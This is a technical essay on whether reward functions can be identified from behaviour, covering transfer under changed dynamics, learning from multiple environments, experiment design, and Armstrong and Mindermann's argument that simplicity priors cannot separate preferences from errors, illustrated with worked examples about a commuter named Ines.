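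Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem affects every action whose odds change. Let $\tau_1$ be the transition probabilities where the learner got its data and $\tau_2$ those where someone uses the learned reward. Choose any number $L(s,a)$ for each state and action. Whatever the true reward function $R_1$ is, some $R_2$ differs from it only by redistribution under $\tau_1$ and satisfies

$$\sum_{s'} \tau_2(s' \mid s,a)\, R_2(s,a,s') = L(s,a) \quad \text{wherever } \tau_1(s,a) \neq \tau_2(s,a)$$

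The proof generalises the arithmetic in the table. For each action, the rewards of the outcomes must satisfy two equations, one for the old average and one for the new. Two different sets of probabilities are never multiples of each other, because each adds up to one, so the equations always have a solution.

This transfer theorem covers any data source that can be computed from the action values $Q(s,a)$, including optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy behaviour, since those values already average over outcomes. The theorem does not cover noisy comparisons of trajectories, in which the person judges each outcome after seeing it. Someone with $R_1$ would be indifferent if asked to compare the two outcomes, while someone with $R_2$ would strongly prefer the first.

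Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories don't determine the shaping term in a reward function, but shaping cancels along every trajectory, whatever the transition probabilities. So if the learner knows the exact form of the noise, a reward function learned from such comparisons gives the right policy even when those probabilities change, as long as the discount factor stays the same and no new transitions become reachable.

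Skalse and Abate show that even a small change in the environment can make the remaining ambiguity matter. If the transition probabilities differ in even one state, the reward functions that fit the data include pairs that rank policies in almost exactly opposite order in the new environment.

Their example is a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to step right, it moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 point for any move that takes the robot right, straight or diagonally, and −1 for any that takes it left. Another could give −1 for a straight step right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed for the matching leftward moves. Trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both. On a dry grid, where the robot always moves in the direction it chooses, a robot maximizing the first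 function goes right, and one maximizing the second goes left.

How alarming this is depends on the rewards one is willing to consider. If the odds in the earlier example moved only from 50/50 to 49/51, an average of −7 would require rewards of 401 and −399. Someone who knew that no reward lay outside the range from −20 to 20 could conclude that the new average was at least 0.6, so the action would still beat doing nothing. In general, if all rewards lie between $-M$ and $M$, an action's average reward can change by at most

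$$M \sum_{s'} \big|\tau_2(s' \mid s,a) - \tau_1(s' \mid s,a)\big|$$

Small changes in the odds are therefore safe if we know a limit on how much any outcome can matter, but we can't infer that limit from behaviour at the old odds.

A change in patience, represented by the discount factor $\gamma$, causes the same problem. Ines's true rewards are 1 for driving straight home, 0 for driving to the river and 2 for the bank. Giving the river a potential of −10 changes them to 1, −9 and 12. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the river route is worth 1.8 under both sets of rewards. With $\gamma = 0.8$, it is worth $0 + 0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$ under the true rewards but $-9 + 0.8 \times 12 = 0.6$ under the shaped ones. A machine using the shaped rewards would then send her straight home, because 0.6 is less than 1. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward learned from behaviour at one discount factor is not guaranteed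 to transfer to any other, unless actions never affect what happens next.

### Do rewards depend on outcomes?

The transfer theorem assumes that the reward for an action can depend on where the action leads. If it depends only on the state and the action, setting out for the river earns the same reward whether or not the road is open. Reward then can't be redistributed among the possible outcomes, so the theorem no longer applies. Skalse and Abate add that this restriction helps only if the true reward function has the restricted form and the learner always returns one of that form.

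Turning each outcome in the two-outcome example into an extra state, and attaching the reward to that state, does not remove the ambiguity. This conversion is always possible, which is why textbooks often treat the choice of form as a convenience. Suppose the action leads to state X or state Y, and leaving X and Y earns 1 and 1, or 11 and −9. The log is still the same under both rewards, and the advice still reverses when the odds change. The ambiguity now takes the form of potential shaping, with potentials of −10 on X and 10 on Y.

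Economists normally use the restricted form and still face the problem. Rawat and Rust point out that reward functions that fit the same behaviour can predict different behaviour once the transition probabilities change. Ines's original rewards and the earlier shaped version (1, 9 and −8) both predict that she takes the river route on 69 percent of evenings. If the river road is closed half the time, and she earns the reward for setting out whether or not it is open, setting out is worth $0 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 2 = 0.9$ under the original rewards and $9 - 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 8 = 5.4$ under the shaped ones. The original rewards then predict that she sets out on 48 percent of evenings, and the shaped ones predict 99 percent.

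The restricted form reduces the unknowns from a free reward for almost every outcome of every action to one potential per state. These are few enough to determine using further environments.

### What behaviour can still predict

Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues and by van der Laan and colleagues showing that economists can predict the effects of certain changes without identifying the reward function.

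Suppose, for example, that the city charges Ines a toll of 1 point for driving straight home. The river route's advantage rises from 0.8 to 1.8 under the original rewards and under every shaped version of them, so the predicted frequency with which she takes it is 86 percent of evenings in every case. Adding the same known amount to two equivalent reward functions leaves them equivalent. The forecaster still needs to know how large the toll is in units of Ines's reward, which requires knowing $\beta$, the reliability of her choices.

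Someone who knew exactly what a person wants still couldn't predict their every choice, because behaviour also depends on beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies this problem for AI systems. The observer sees a system's decisions, the circumstances, and how well each decision turned out by the system's own standard, but doesn't know the system's *world model*, its picture of what causes what. The paper assumes that the system maximises expected utility and is *grounded*, meaning that it is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watched it.

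In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure also affects recovery, and 40 percent of patients have a particular level of it, written $Z = 1$. The records show the following shares of all patients:

| Treatment | $Z = 1$, good outcome | $Z = 1$, bad outcome | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to $Z = 1$. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree with all the records. In one, treatment 1 would help 80 percent of these patients and treatment 0 would help 20 percent. In the other, treatment 1 would help 40 percent and treatment 0 would help 80 percent. An observer cannot tell which model the AI uses, so cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

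The records still narrow the range. Nobody has seen how the other 60 percent would respond at $Z = 1$, so the AI might believe that all of them would do well or that none would. Its estimate of the share of patients helped must therefore lie between 40 and 100 percent for treatment 1, and between 20 and 80 percent for treatment 0. This puts its estimate of treatment 1's advantage between $0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4$ and $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. Bellot and colleagues report these limits as worst cases of −0.4 for treatment 1 and −0.8 for treatment 0.

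An observer can exclude a decision $d^*$ exactly when the worst case for some other decision $d$ is better than the best case for $d^*$. If the system sees no further information about the patient, their condition reduces to

$$P_d(Y{=}1, z) - \big[P_{d^*}(Y{=}1, z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)\big] > 0$$

where $Y = 1$ is a good outcome and $z$ is the value that the intervention imposes. The term $1 - P_{d^*}(z)$ is the share of cases in which nobody has seen that value. If 90 percent of patients already had $Z = 1$, and the shares with that level and a good outcome were 80 percent under treatment 1 and 30 percent under treatment 0, the left side would be $0.8 - (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.4$. The observer could then be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0.

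Less information about the change gives weaker predictions. Bellot and colleagues consider moving the AI to older patients, 90 percent of whom have $Z = 1$ for unknown reasons. For patients with $Z = 1$, the worst cases become −0.55 for treatment 1 and −1 for treatment 0, and −1 is the value one would assume with no data. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, both worst cases are −1 and the observer cannot exclude any decision.

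The case closest to value learning is an AI that pursues a proxy for the recorded outcome. If at least 90 percent of the recorded good outcomes are also good by the AI's own standard, the worst cases for the second-drug example are −0.64 and −0.82. If nothing connects the two standards, both worst cases return to −1. So behaviour can support predictions even when the goal is uncertain, if something limits how far the goal can differ from what the observer measures.

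### Watching the same person in several environments

The linear equations behind the transfer theorem also suggest a remedy, which is to learn an action's average reward under different odds. An action with two outcomes has two unknown rewards, and its averages at 50/50 and at 10/90 give two equations, so an observer who learned both averages could solve for both rewards. An action with $n$ outcomes requires $n$ sets of odds, none of which is a weighted combination of the others.

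Behaviour does not reveal the averages directly, since it leaves the potentials open. But it can reveal the potentials when the same person acts in different environments. Suppose the reward depends only on the state and the action, and the noise model is known. A change to the reward function escapes detection in both environments only if some potentials $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ satisfy

$$\gamma_1\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau_1}[\Phi_1(S')] - \Phi_1(s) = \gamma_2\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau_2}[\Phi_2(S')] - \Phi_2(s) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

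Each side of these equations expresses the same change in reward in terms of one of the two environments. In a task that never ends, constant potentials are always solutions. If they are the only solutions, the two environments together identify the reward function up to an added constant, which doesn't affect any decision in such a task.

Cao and colleagues proved a result of this kind, which Rawat and Rust summarise as requiring two environments with "sufficiently different transition laws". *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) expresses the requirement as a condition on the rank of a matrix, which a computer can check before anyone collects data. With $n$ states there are $2n$ unknown potentials, and the equations must leave only one degree of freedom, so the rank must be $2n - 1$.

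Ines shows how this works. As before, $d$, $o$ and $b$ are the rewards for driving straight home, driving out and the bank. With the river road always open, she takes it on 69 percent of evenings. With the road closed half the time, she sets out on 48 percent. With $\beta = 1$, these frequencies give

$$o + 0.9\,b - d = 0.8 \qquad\qquad o + 0.45\,b - d = -0.1$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $0.45\,b = 0.9$, so the bank is worth 2. The observer now knows that Ines's pleasure comes from the bank and not from the drive. It also knows that $o$ is 1 less than $d$, but not what either is, because adding the same number to both affects neither equation. That number is the potential of the office. It would matter only if Ines could choose whether to go to the office, so a third environment would have to include that choice to reveal it.

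The calculation relied on the restricted form of reward. If a closed road has its own reward $c$, the second frequency shows only that $c$ is 1 less than $d$, and the bank could again be worth anything. Closing the road more or less often would not help, because the observer can already predict what she would do from the two frequencies. The observer would have to ask her about the bank on its own, as in comparisons of fragments.

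Some new environments add no information. The observer could have predicted Ines's response to a known toll from her earlier trips, so watching her pay it would reveal nothing new about the potentials. It would reveal $\beta$, though, if that were unknown and the toll were in the same units as the reward. Observing people who discount the future differently can substitute for observing different environments. According to Rawat and Rust, Yao and colleagues showed in 2024 that watching experts with different planning horizons identifies both the rewards and the discount factors, provided the experts share a reward function.

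All these results take the model of human error as given, and more environments do not supply it.

### Combining sources of data

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data leaves strictly less ambiguity about the reward function than using either alone, as long as neither contains all the information in the other.

Action values and the total rewards of whole trajectories are a clear example of data that complement each other. Action values determine the potentials but not how reward is divided among outcomes, while trajectory totals determine that division but not the potentials. Together they determine the reward of every reachable transition. Such data are hard to get because people do not normally report exact values for actions or whole trajectories.

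The data people do provide often reduce the ambiguity less. For example, in the same environment and with unlimited data, adding Boltzmann-rational demonstrations to noisy comparisons of whole trajectories gains nothing, because the comparisons already determine everything the demonstrations do. The demonstrations may still help in practice, where data are limited and the noise model is uncertain. Skalse and colleagues note that most data sources have similar ambiguities within one environment, and see more promise in data from several environments.

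Noiseless comparisons and optimal behaviour complement each other better. If the river road is closed half the time, a perfectly reliable Ines ranks the evenings in the same order whether the bank is worth 2 or 50, but her driving straight home rules out 50. Her comparisons also show that she prefers an open river road to the direct one, which her behaviour alone would not have shown.

Data that reduce ambiguity can still fail the test. To support a move to new odds, the combined data must determine how reward is divided among the outcomes of the actions whose odds will change. At least one source must distinguish between those outcomes.

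### Choosing informative experiments

A learner that can choose its environments can pick ones that reduce the ambiguity. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) considered a learner that can impose any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states and actions and then watch an optimal agent. If rewards depend only on the state, the learner can recover them up to positive scaling and an added constant, which is as much as optimal behaviour can reveal. The number of experiments the learner needs grows only logarithmically.

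So few experiments are enough because each one can halve the remaining uncertainty. Suppose the learner offers the agent a choice between a middling state and a gamble on the best and worst states. The odds at which the agent switches from one option to the other give the value of the middling state. Each experiment can halve the range in which those odds lie, so ten experiments narrow it about a thousandfold.

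Real experimenters have less control. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds to it. In one example, rangers choose how often to patrol each area, and poachers then choose where to go. A poacher's expected gain in an area is an average over where the rangers might be, so one fixed patrol strategy reveals only averages, like the 50/50 odds above.

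Suppose rangers divide their time equally between north and south, and poachers do too. Patrols may deter the poachers equally in both places, or the poachers may ignore patrols. More data from the same patrol would not distinguish these explanations, however much we collected. But if the rangers spend 80 percent of their time in the north, poachers who fear them will mostly move south, and poachers who ignore them will not.

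Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, if the leader plays a single fixed strategy, no method can guarantee with probability above one half that the leader's loss falls below a certain positive level, even with unlimited observations. When the leader chooses its strategies adaptively, they prove that with high probability the loss shrinks in proportion to $d/\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $K$ is the number of interactions and $d$ is the number of features that make up the follower's reward. Halving the loss therefore takes about four times as many interactions, and no method can improve on this dependence on $K$.

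The guarantee requires that the learner knows the relevant features, that the reward is a weighted sum of them, and that the follower responds to the leader's actual strategy with a known kind of noise. It does not require full identification, because the aim is to choose a good strategy for the leader and the experiments only have to settle the differences that affect that choice. Recovering the reward exactly from one fixed strategy would require the follower's options to provide $d$ independent comparisons, which takes at least $d + 1$ options.

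### Which conditions could a society meet?

These results concern one agent, or a few agents with the same reward function. Whether they apply to a whole society's values depends on how far their conditions hold there. The last column of the table is a judgement and has not been proved.

| Condition | Where it is needed | Could a society meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function stays the same | Every remedy | Plausibly for everyday trade-offs over a few years, hardly over generations |
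| People know what their actions lead to | Learning from behaviour | Often for commuting or shopping, rarely for new technologies |
| Environments differ in the right places | Observation in several environments | Partly, through road closures, new laws and local differences |
| The learner can choose the environment | Chosen experiments | For small, reversible policies |
| People can judge outcomes they have not lived through | Comparisons | For outcomes they understand well |

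The first condition is the easiest to violate without noticing. Comparing drivers in different countries varies the people as well as the environment. Suppose the unreliable river road is used by another driver, who values the bank at 3 and otherwise shares Ines's rewards. This driver's advantage from setting out is $0 + 0.45 \times 3 - 1 = 0.35$. An observer who attributes both drivers' choices to one reward function gets $0.45\,b = 0.8 - 0.35$ and concludes that the bank is worth 1, which is less than it is worth to either driver.

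The second condition is what economists call *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe this as a strong assumption. It is most plausible where people make the same choice often and soon see the results, which is also where the environment has changed least.

Decisions about the long-run future are the opposite case, because a society cannot try out several constitutions or energy systems on the same people and then start again. Behaviour can contribute little here. In the condition that Bellot and colleagues derived for excluding a decision, $P(z)$ is close to zero for circumstances that almost nobody has lived in, and the left side of the inequality is close to −1, however much data there is about ordinary life. Comparisons can cover more circumstances, because people can judge a future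 without living in it, but only as well as they can imagine it.

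## Whether simplicity can separate what people want from how they err

The remedies described so far all start from a known model of how people err. If that model is in doubt, one could try to learn it from behaviour too, by looking for the simplest account of what a person wants and what mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this can't work. They prove part of their case and conjecture the rest, and the conjecture has drawn serious objections.

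### One lunch, many explanations

Ines chooses cake over salad every day at the office canteen. She may like cake best, or she may want the salad more but give in to temptation. A machine that orders her lunch should bring cake in the first case and salad in the second.

Armstrong and Mindermann split any such explanation into two parts, a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$. The planner is the process, with all its errors, that turns what Ines wants into what she does. Together they produce her policy:

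$$p(R) = \pi$$

The learner sees only $\pi$ and has to infer $p$ and $R$ from it, like someone trying to guess two numbers from their product, 12. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner knows $\pi$ completely, including what Ines would do in situations that never arise, to separate this problem from a lack of data. Watching her in more environments would therefore add nothing.

The smallest version has two possible reward functions and four possible planners:

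| Planner | If Ines prefers cake | If Ines prefers salad |
|---|---|---|
| Takes what she prefers | Cake | Salad |
| Takes what she does not prefer | Salad | Cake |
| Always takes cake | Cake | Cake |
| Always takes salad | Salad | Salad |

Four of the eight combinations produce cake, two in each column. A learner that starts out treating all eight as equally probable will still give even odds to the two preferences after thirty years of cake. The same happens on any scale. The probability of the behaviour given a reward function is

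$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

and if every planner is equally probable, this sum is the same for every $R$. Bayes' rule then returns the prior unchanged.

Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. The proof takes one line, because a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives satisfies this. A less crude example is a planner that is perfectly rational except that it returns $\pi$ when given $R$, so it errs only for people with exactly those wants.

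Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. This is much worse than the ambiguity that remains when the planner is known. Armstrong and Mindermann regard the theorem as a case of Hume's principle that facts about what is cannot by themselves imply what ought to be.

### What the learner stands to lose

Suppose a machine must now act for Ines without knowing which reward function is hers. Whatever policy $\pi$ it follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible:

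$$\max_{R}\ \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\ \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Tom Everitt and colleagues proved the bound in 2017 for a machine whose reward signal is corrupted. In Ines's case, her planner corrupts the signal. One reviewer for NIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that published Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, thought extending the theorem to this case took little work and advised them to emphasize simplicity.

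The factor of one half arises because $-R$ is a candidate whenever $R$ is. Let $M$ be the largest possible regret, and suppose it occurs when someone follows $\pi'$ and the true reward is $R$. Then $M = V_R^* - V_R^{\pi'}$, where $V_R^*$ is the value of the best policy under $R$. Any other policy $\pi$ loses $V_R^* - V_R^{\pi}$ if the true reward is $R$. If the true reward is $-R$, it loses at least $V_R^{\pi} - V_R^{\pi'}$, because following $\pi'$ instead was possible. The two losses add up to at least $M$, so at least one of them is $M/2$ or more.

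For a single lunch, let $R$ give 1 for cake and −1 for salad. Bringing cake loses nothing if $R$ is true and 2 if $-R$ is true. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average in either case, half the maximum, and no policy can guarantee a smaller average loss. But this bound concerns the worst case, which might be very improbable.

### Measuring the length of an explanation

Results like these are called "no free lunch" theorems, in which no learning method beats any other if every possibility counts equally. The usual response is to apply Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more credence. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K_L(x)$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program in a language $L$ that outputs $x$. The corresponding prior gives $x$ a weight of about $2^{-K_L(x)}$, so each extra bit halves the probability, and an explanation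 that is ten bits shorter starts out about a thousand times as probable.

Any compatible pair yields Ines's policy once someone runs the planner on the reward function. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. But some pairs are hardly any longer, and Armstrong and Mindermann construct three of them:

1. $(p_\pi, 0)$: Ines wants nothing, and her planner takes cake regardless.
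2. $(p_g, R_\pi)$: Ines always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and her reward is 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else.
3. $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$: Ines always takes the action with the lowest reward, and her reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else.

They call these pairs *degenerate*. Each fits her behaviour perfectly but contains no information about what she wants beyond what was already in the list of what she does. The greedy pair is closely related to the reward function that economists can always build from the logarithm of choice probabilities.

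The degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the shortest compatible pair because each can be built from it with little extra code. A few instructions run the shortest pair's planner on its reward function and produce $\pi$. One more instruction makes a planner that ignores its input and returns $\pi$, and a reward of zero takes almost no code. The greedy pair needs a check for whether an action is the one $\pi$ picks, and a loop that finds the action with the highest reward. The double negative adds two minus signs to the greedy pair. If all of these additions take at most $c$ bits, each degenerate pair is within $c$ bits of the shortest.

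Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if $c$ is small in it. Some condition like this is necessary because one can invent a language that writes any given pair as a single 0. Defining a reasonable language in general is a long-standing open problem.

The size of $c$ matters because a difference of twenty bits, less than three characters of ordinary text, changes the prior by a factor of about a million. The NIPS reviewer complained that the constant could be large and asked for an upper bound. The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are close in length to the shortest pair, but not that they are the most probable.

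Other measures of simplicity don't change much. Penalizing computing time as well as length would count against the greedy planner, which works out Ines's choice again for every dish on the counter, but not against the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy. The other planners can run as fast too if they have access to the reward function's code. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would still allow mixtures of these pairs, such as one in which Ines wants nothing on even dates and whatever she does on odd dates.

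### Wanting the opposite

Armstrong and Mindermann have another result that needs no degenerate pair. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that reverses every reward and then proceeds like $p$, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

If a pair fits Ines's behaviour, the pair with both halves negated fits it equally well, just as −3 and −4 have the same product as 3 and 4. Negation takes only a few bits to describe, and negating again restores the original, so neither pair can be more than $c$ bits longer than the other.

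Suppose everyone who knows Ines agrees on the sensible explanation, that she would be better off with salad by her own standards but takes cake when it is in sight. The canteen also has a spoiled salad, which she never touches. The table gives five explanations of the same lunches.

| Explanation | Cake | Salad | Spoiled salad | What a machine should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible: chooses well unless cake is in sight | 0.2 | 0.6 | −1 | Salad |
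| Indifferent: takes cake regardless | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| Greedy: takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | Cake |
| Double negative: takes the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | Anything but cake |
| Sensible pair negated: reverses every reward, then chooses as in the first row | −0.2 | −0.6 | 1 | Spoiled salad |

If the first row is true, a machine that adopts the greedy pair just copies Ines's choices and loses 0.4 per lunch. One that adopts the negated pair loses 1.6 per lunch, the largest possible loss on this menu.

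A learner that averages the two candidates by probability is no safer. If $R$ and $-R$ are equally probable, the average reward of every dish is zero and the learner has no reason to do anything. If some quirk of the programming language makes $R$ 60% probable and $-R$ 40%, the average is $0.6R - 0.4R = 0.2R$. This ranks the dishes as $R$ does, so the learner always brings salad. If the quirk favours $-R$ by the same margin, the average is $-0.2R$ and the learner always brings the spoiled salad.

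A single extra assumption would be enough to choose between a reward function and its negation, for example that people do better by their own standards than they would by pursuing the opposite. It is hard to imagine anyone disputing this, but it is a *normative assumption*, meaning one about what people want or how they err that observation alone cannot supply. The negation result shows that a preference for short programs doesn't supply it either.

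### Is the sensible explanation longer?

Armstrong and Mindermann can conclude that simplicity would lead a learner to a degenerate pair only if the sensible pair is also much longer than the shortest ones. They have no proof of this and call it a conjecture. "Sensible" means in agreement with human judgements about rationality, and they point out that anyone who could define this formally would have nearly solved the original problem. The draft sent to the reviewers assumed something similar as a premise of a theorem. The reviewer who asked about the constant called this a strong assumption without justification, then found Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation convincing.

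They offer three arguments for the conjecture. One is that human error is complex. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's wants and errors must specify how strong this "anchoring" bias is for that person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. For Ines, it would have to specify how much her temptation depends on her hunger, the cake's distance from the till and who is standing behind her. In a degenerate pair, by contrast, her errors are zero everywhere or the same everywhere.

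A second argument is that judgements of rationality depend on who makes them. Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky asked people which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles. People disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Whether Ines's cake counts as a lapse therefore depends on the judge as well as on Ines, and her policy contains no information about the judge.

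The last argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked, without success, for a rule for inferring preferences from behaviour. The most explicit rule they have found, the economists' theory of revealed preference, assumes that people choose rationally, so it implies that Ines prefers cake.

### The comparison with physics

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, replied that if the case against Occam's razor showed that it can't find what Ines wants, it would equally show that it can't find the laws of nature. Physicists explain all the events in the universe, $E$, by initial conditions $C$ and laws $L$, so that $L(C) = E$. This explanation has degenerate rivals too. The universe might have begun as an empty void with a law under which $E$ then happens, or the initial conditions might be a list of everything in $E$, with laws that do nothing. Both are only slightly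 longer than the shortest explanation. The three further arguments also carry over, since the laws of physics are complicated, contain more information than the events, and remain incomplete after centuries of effort.

Kokotajlo then suggested that the sensible pair may be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, which is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove. Every degenerate pair contains a program for the policy. If the shortest such program is the sensible pair, then every degenerate pair consists of the sensible pair plus some extra code. A search from short programs to long ones would reach the sensible pair first, and twenty bits of extra code would make each degenerate alternative about a million times less probable.

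A program that reproduces thirty years of Ines's lunches has to get the exceptions right, such as the days when the cake was hidden behind a pillar and she took salad. The shortest rule that covers all the lunches could be "she wants to eat well but gives in to sweets she can see", just as a law of gravity is shorter than a table of planetary positions.

The three arguments for the conjecture barely weaken this hypothesis. The sensible pair can be very complex and still be the shortest program for a very complex policy. The argument about extra information is also weak, because every program contains information that its output lacks. A long record of failure shows that the answer is hard to find, but it could still be short.

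Armstrong's best answer in the discussion that followed was a sharper form of the argument from extra information. The sensible pair determines both what Ines does and how far each of her choices falls short of the best one, so it must be at least as long as the shortest program that outputs both. Armstrong compared this to a compressed file that unpacks into two pictures, which has to be larger than a file with only the first picture unless the second follows simply from the first. If $n$ programs no longer than the sensible one generate the behaviour, then picking out the sensible one takes about $\log_2 n$ further bits, which is zero for one program and about twenty for a million.

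Kokotajlo objected that this begs the question, because if the sensible pair is the shortest program for the behaviour, it also yields the record of errors with no added complexity. Armstrong granted that this was possible but thought it needed support, and he took the lack of any known simple way to derive errors from behaviour as evidence against it. Neither can settle the point, since nobody can compute the shortest program for a human being. I think the conjecture is plausible but unproven.

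The physics comparison also assumes that the razor finds true laws, which some dispute. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) finds no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and examines instead whether choosing by simplicity leads to good decisions. That question suits Ines's case, because a wrong choice among equally accurate explanations can put spoiled salad on her tray.

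Even if the razor works in physics, physicists need something different from it. Armstrong argued that they want to predict events, which corresponds to knowing Ines's policy. With unlimited data and computing power they would be finished, but a machine that could predict Ines perfectly would still be unable to tell whether to bring her cake.

A commenter added that prediction doesn't require a split into two parts in either case, but that counterfactual reasoning does, because we ask what would have happened under other circumstances by changing the initial conditions and keeping the laws. Kokotajlo agreed and thought this restored the parallel. Suppose we ask what would have happened if someone had posted the nuclear launch codes on the internet. If the initial conditions are the void and the only law is that $E$ happens, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so the answer is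 that everything would have been fine. Another participant replied that a good predictor can answer the question without such a split, by adding the posting of the codes to the data and predicting what comes next.

That reply works for only some questions about Ines. Her policy specifies what she would eat if cake cost ten times as much, but not what she would eat if she made no mistakes. Answering the second question requires keeping her reward function and replacing her planner, and a machine meant to choose better than Ines has to answer it.

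Another comment in the same discussion identified what seems to be the most important difference. The history of the universe shows the same laws acting in countless situations, so a wrong guess about the laws soon fails on a new case. Ines's planner takes a whole reward function as its input, and we only ever see what it does with one, because no experiment can give her someone else's wants.

Kokotajlo's objection is weakest against the negation result. Kokotajlo argued that any theory has a twin with two negations that cancel out, and that a search by length would find the original before the twin. But the two pairs of planner and reward function are negations of each other, so neither is the original. Such a twin is harmless in physics because it makes the same predictions. In value learning, however, the machine keeps only the reward function and pursues it with a better planner. If it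 has inferred the wrong pair, the negation in the old planner no longer cancels the one in the reward function, and the machine pursues the opposite of what the person wants.

Kokotajlo also doubted that simplicity would be enough, for a different reason. The shortest program for a person's behaviour probably has many components and doesn't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to decide which components a machine should be faithful to and which it should improve on. If the pull of the cake is one component among dozens, we can't tell from the program's length whether it belongs to Ines's wants or to her mistakes.

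### Listening to Ines, or looking inside her head

After lunch, Ines often says that she should have had the salad. This does not rule out the idea that she wants nothing, because speaking is behaviour too, and a planner that ignores reward can produce the remark as easily as it can take the cake. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, compares the problem to a dishonest politician's speech, which nobody should take literally. One of the simplest explanations of all human talk is that people are always rational and say whatever serves their ends. Adding every psychology paper, or every human's complete policy, to the evidence does not rule out this explanation.

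Armstrong hopes that a few labelled examples of wants and errors would let a learner interpret the rest of the literature on preferences as people intend it. Without those examples, the learner faces a circular problem, however clever it is, because it needs some grasp of what a preference is before it can learn from texts about preferences.

Looking inside a person could help more. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money, in which case she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, in which case she estimates her chance from his manner and calls if it is below one half. Here she would have judged from his confident play that he holds the one hand that beats hers. For this bet, the two reward functions are exact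 negatives of each other, and both explain the call, but the calculations in her head are different.

So the negation result is about behaviour, and knowing how the behaviour comes about could break the tie. Someone would still have to know which part of Alice's brain represents "chance of winning". In a July 2020 talk, Armstrong illustrated the difficulty with a diagram of an agent: observations feed into knowledge, and knowledge and preferences together determine the action. Without the labels, one can swap "knowledge" and "preferences" and the diagram still fits.

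Daniel Filan asked whether "preference" should mean something richer than just anything in the head that affects decisions. Armstrong agreed, and said that each assumption about the agent's structure rules out a huge number of possibilities, but that the assumptions in the diagram were far from enough.

### Defining goals through intelligence

Some later work supplies the missing assumption by defining a goal as something an agent pursues competently. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes a method that Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018 for judging whether a system is an agent or "just a device". They give simpler utility functions a higher prior probability and assume that an agent takes the best action except for occasional random ones. That assumption fixes the planner in advance, which rules out the indifferent and negated explanations. It also means that a person's regular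 weakness for cake has to count as something they want.

Vanessa Kosoy takes a more general approach in *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023* (2023). Kosoy doesn't specify a planner but asks how hard it would be to do as well as the agent does. If we already know the agent's beliefs about the world, the measure is

$$g_0(\pi) = \sup_U \Big( \min_{\pi' :\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U]\, \ge\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]} K(\pi') \;-\; K(U) \Big)$$

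The score of a utility function $U$ is the complexity of the simplest policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well as the agent's policy $\pi$ by the standard of $U$, minus the complexity of $U$. The score is high if $U$ is simple but only complex policies do as well as $\pi$ by its standard. The utility functions with the highest scores are the candidates for what the agent wants.

Kosoy expects the final version to use a measure of complexity that also counts computation. Otherwise a short program might get a low complexity score even if it matched Ines's behavior only by searching through vast numbers of plans. Suppose her policy has a complexity of 1,000 on such a measure. This figure and those below are invented.

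| Candidate goal for Ines | Complexity of the goal | Simplest policy that does as well as she does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good health and pleasant food | 100 | 700 | 600 |
| Doing whatever Ines does | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Nothing at all | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Bad health and unpleasant food | 101 | 20 | −81 |

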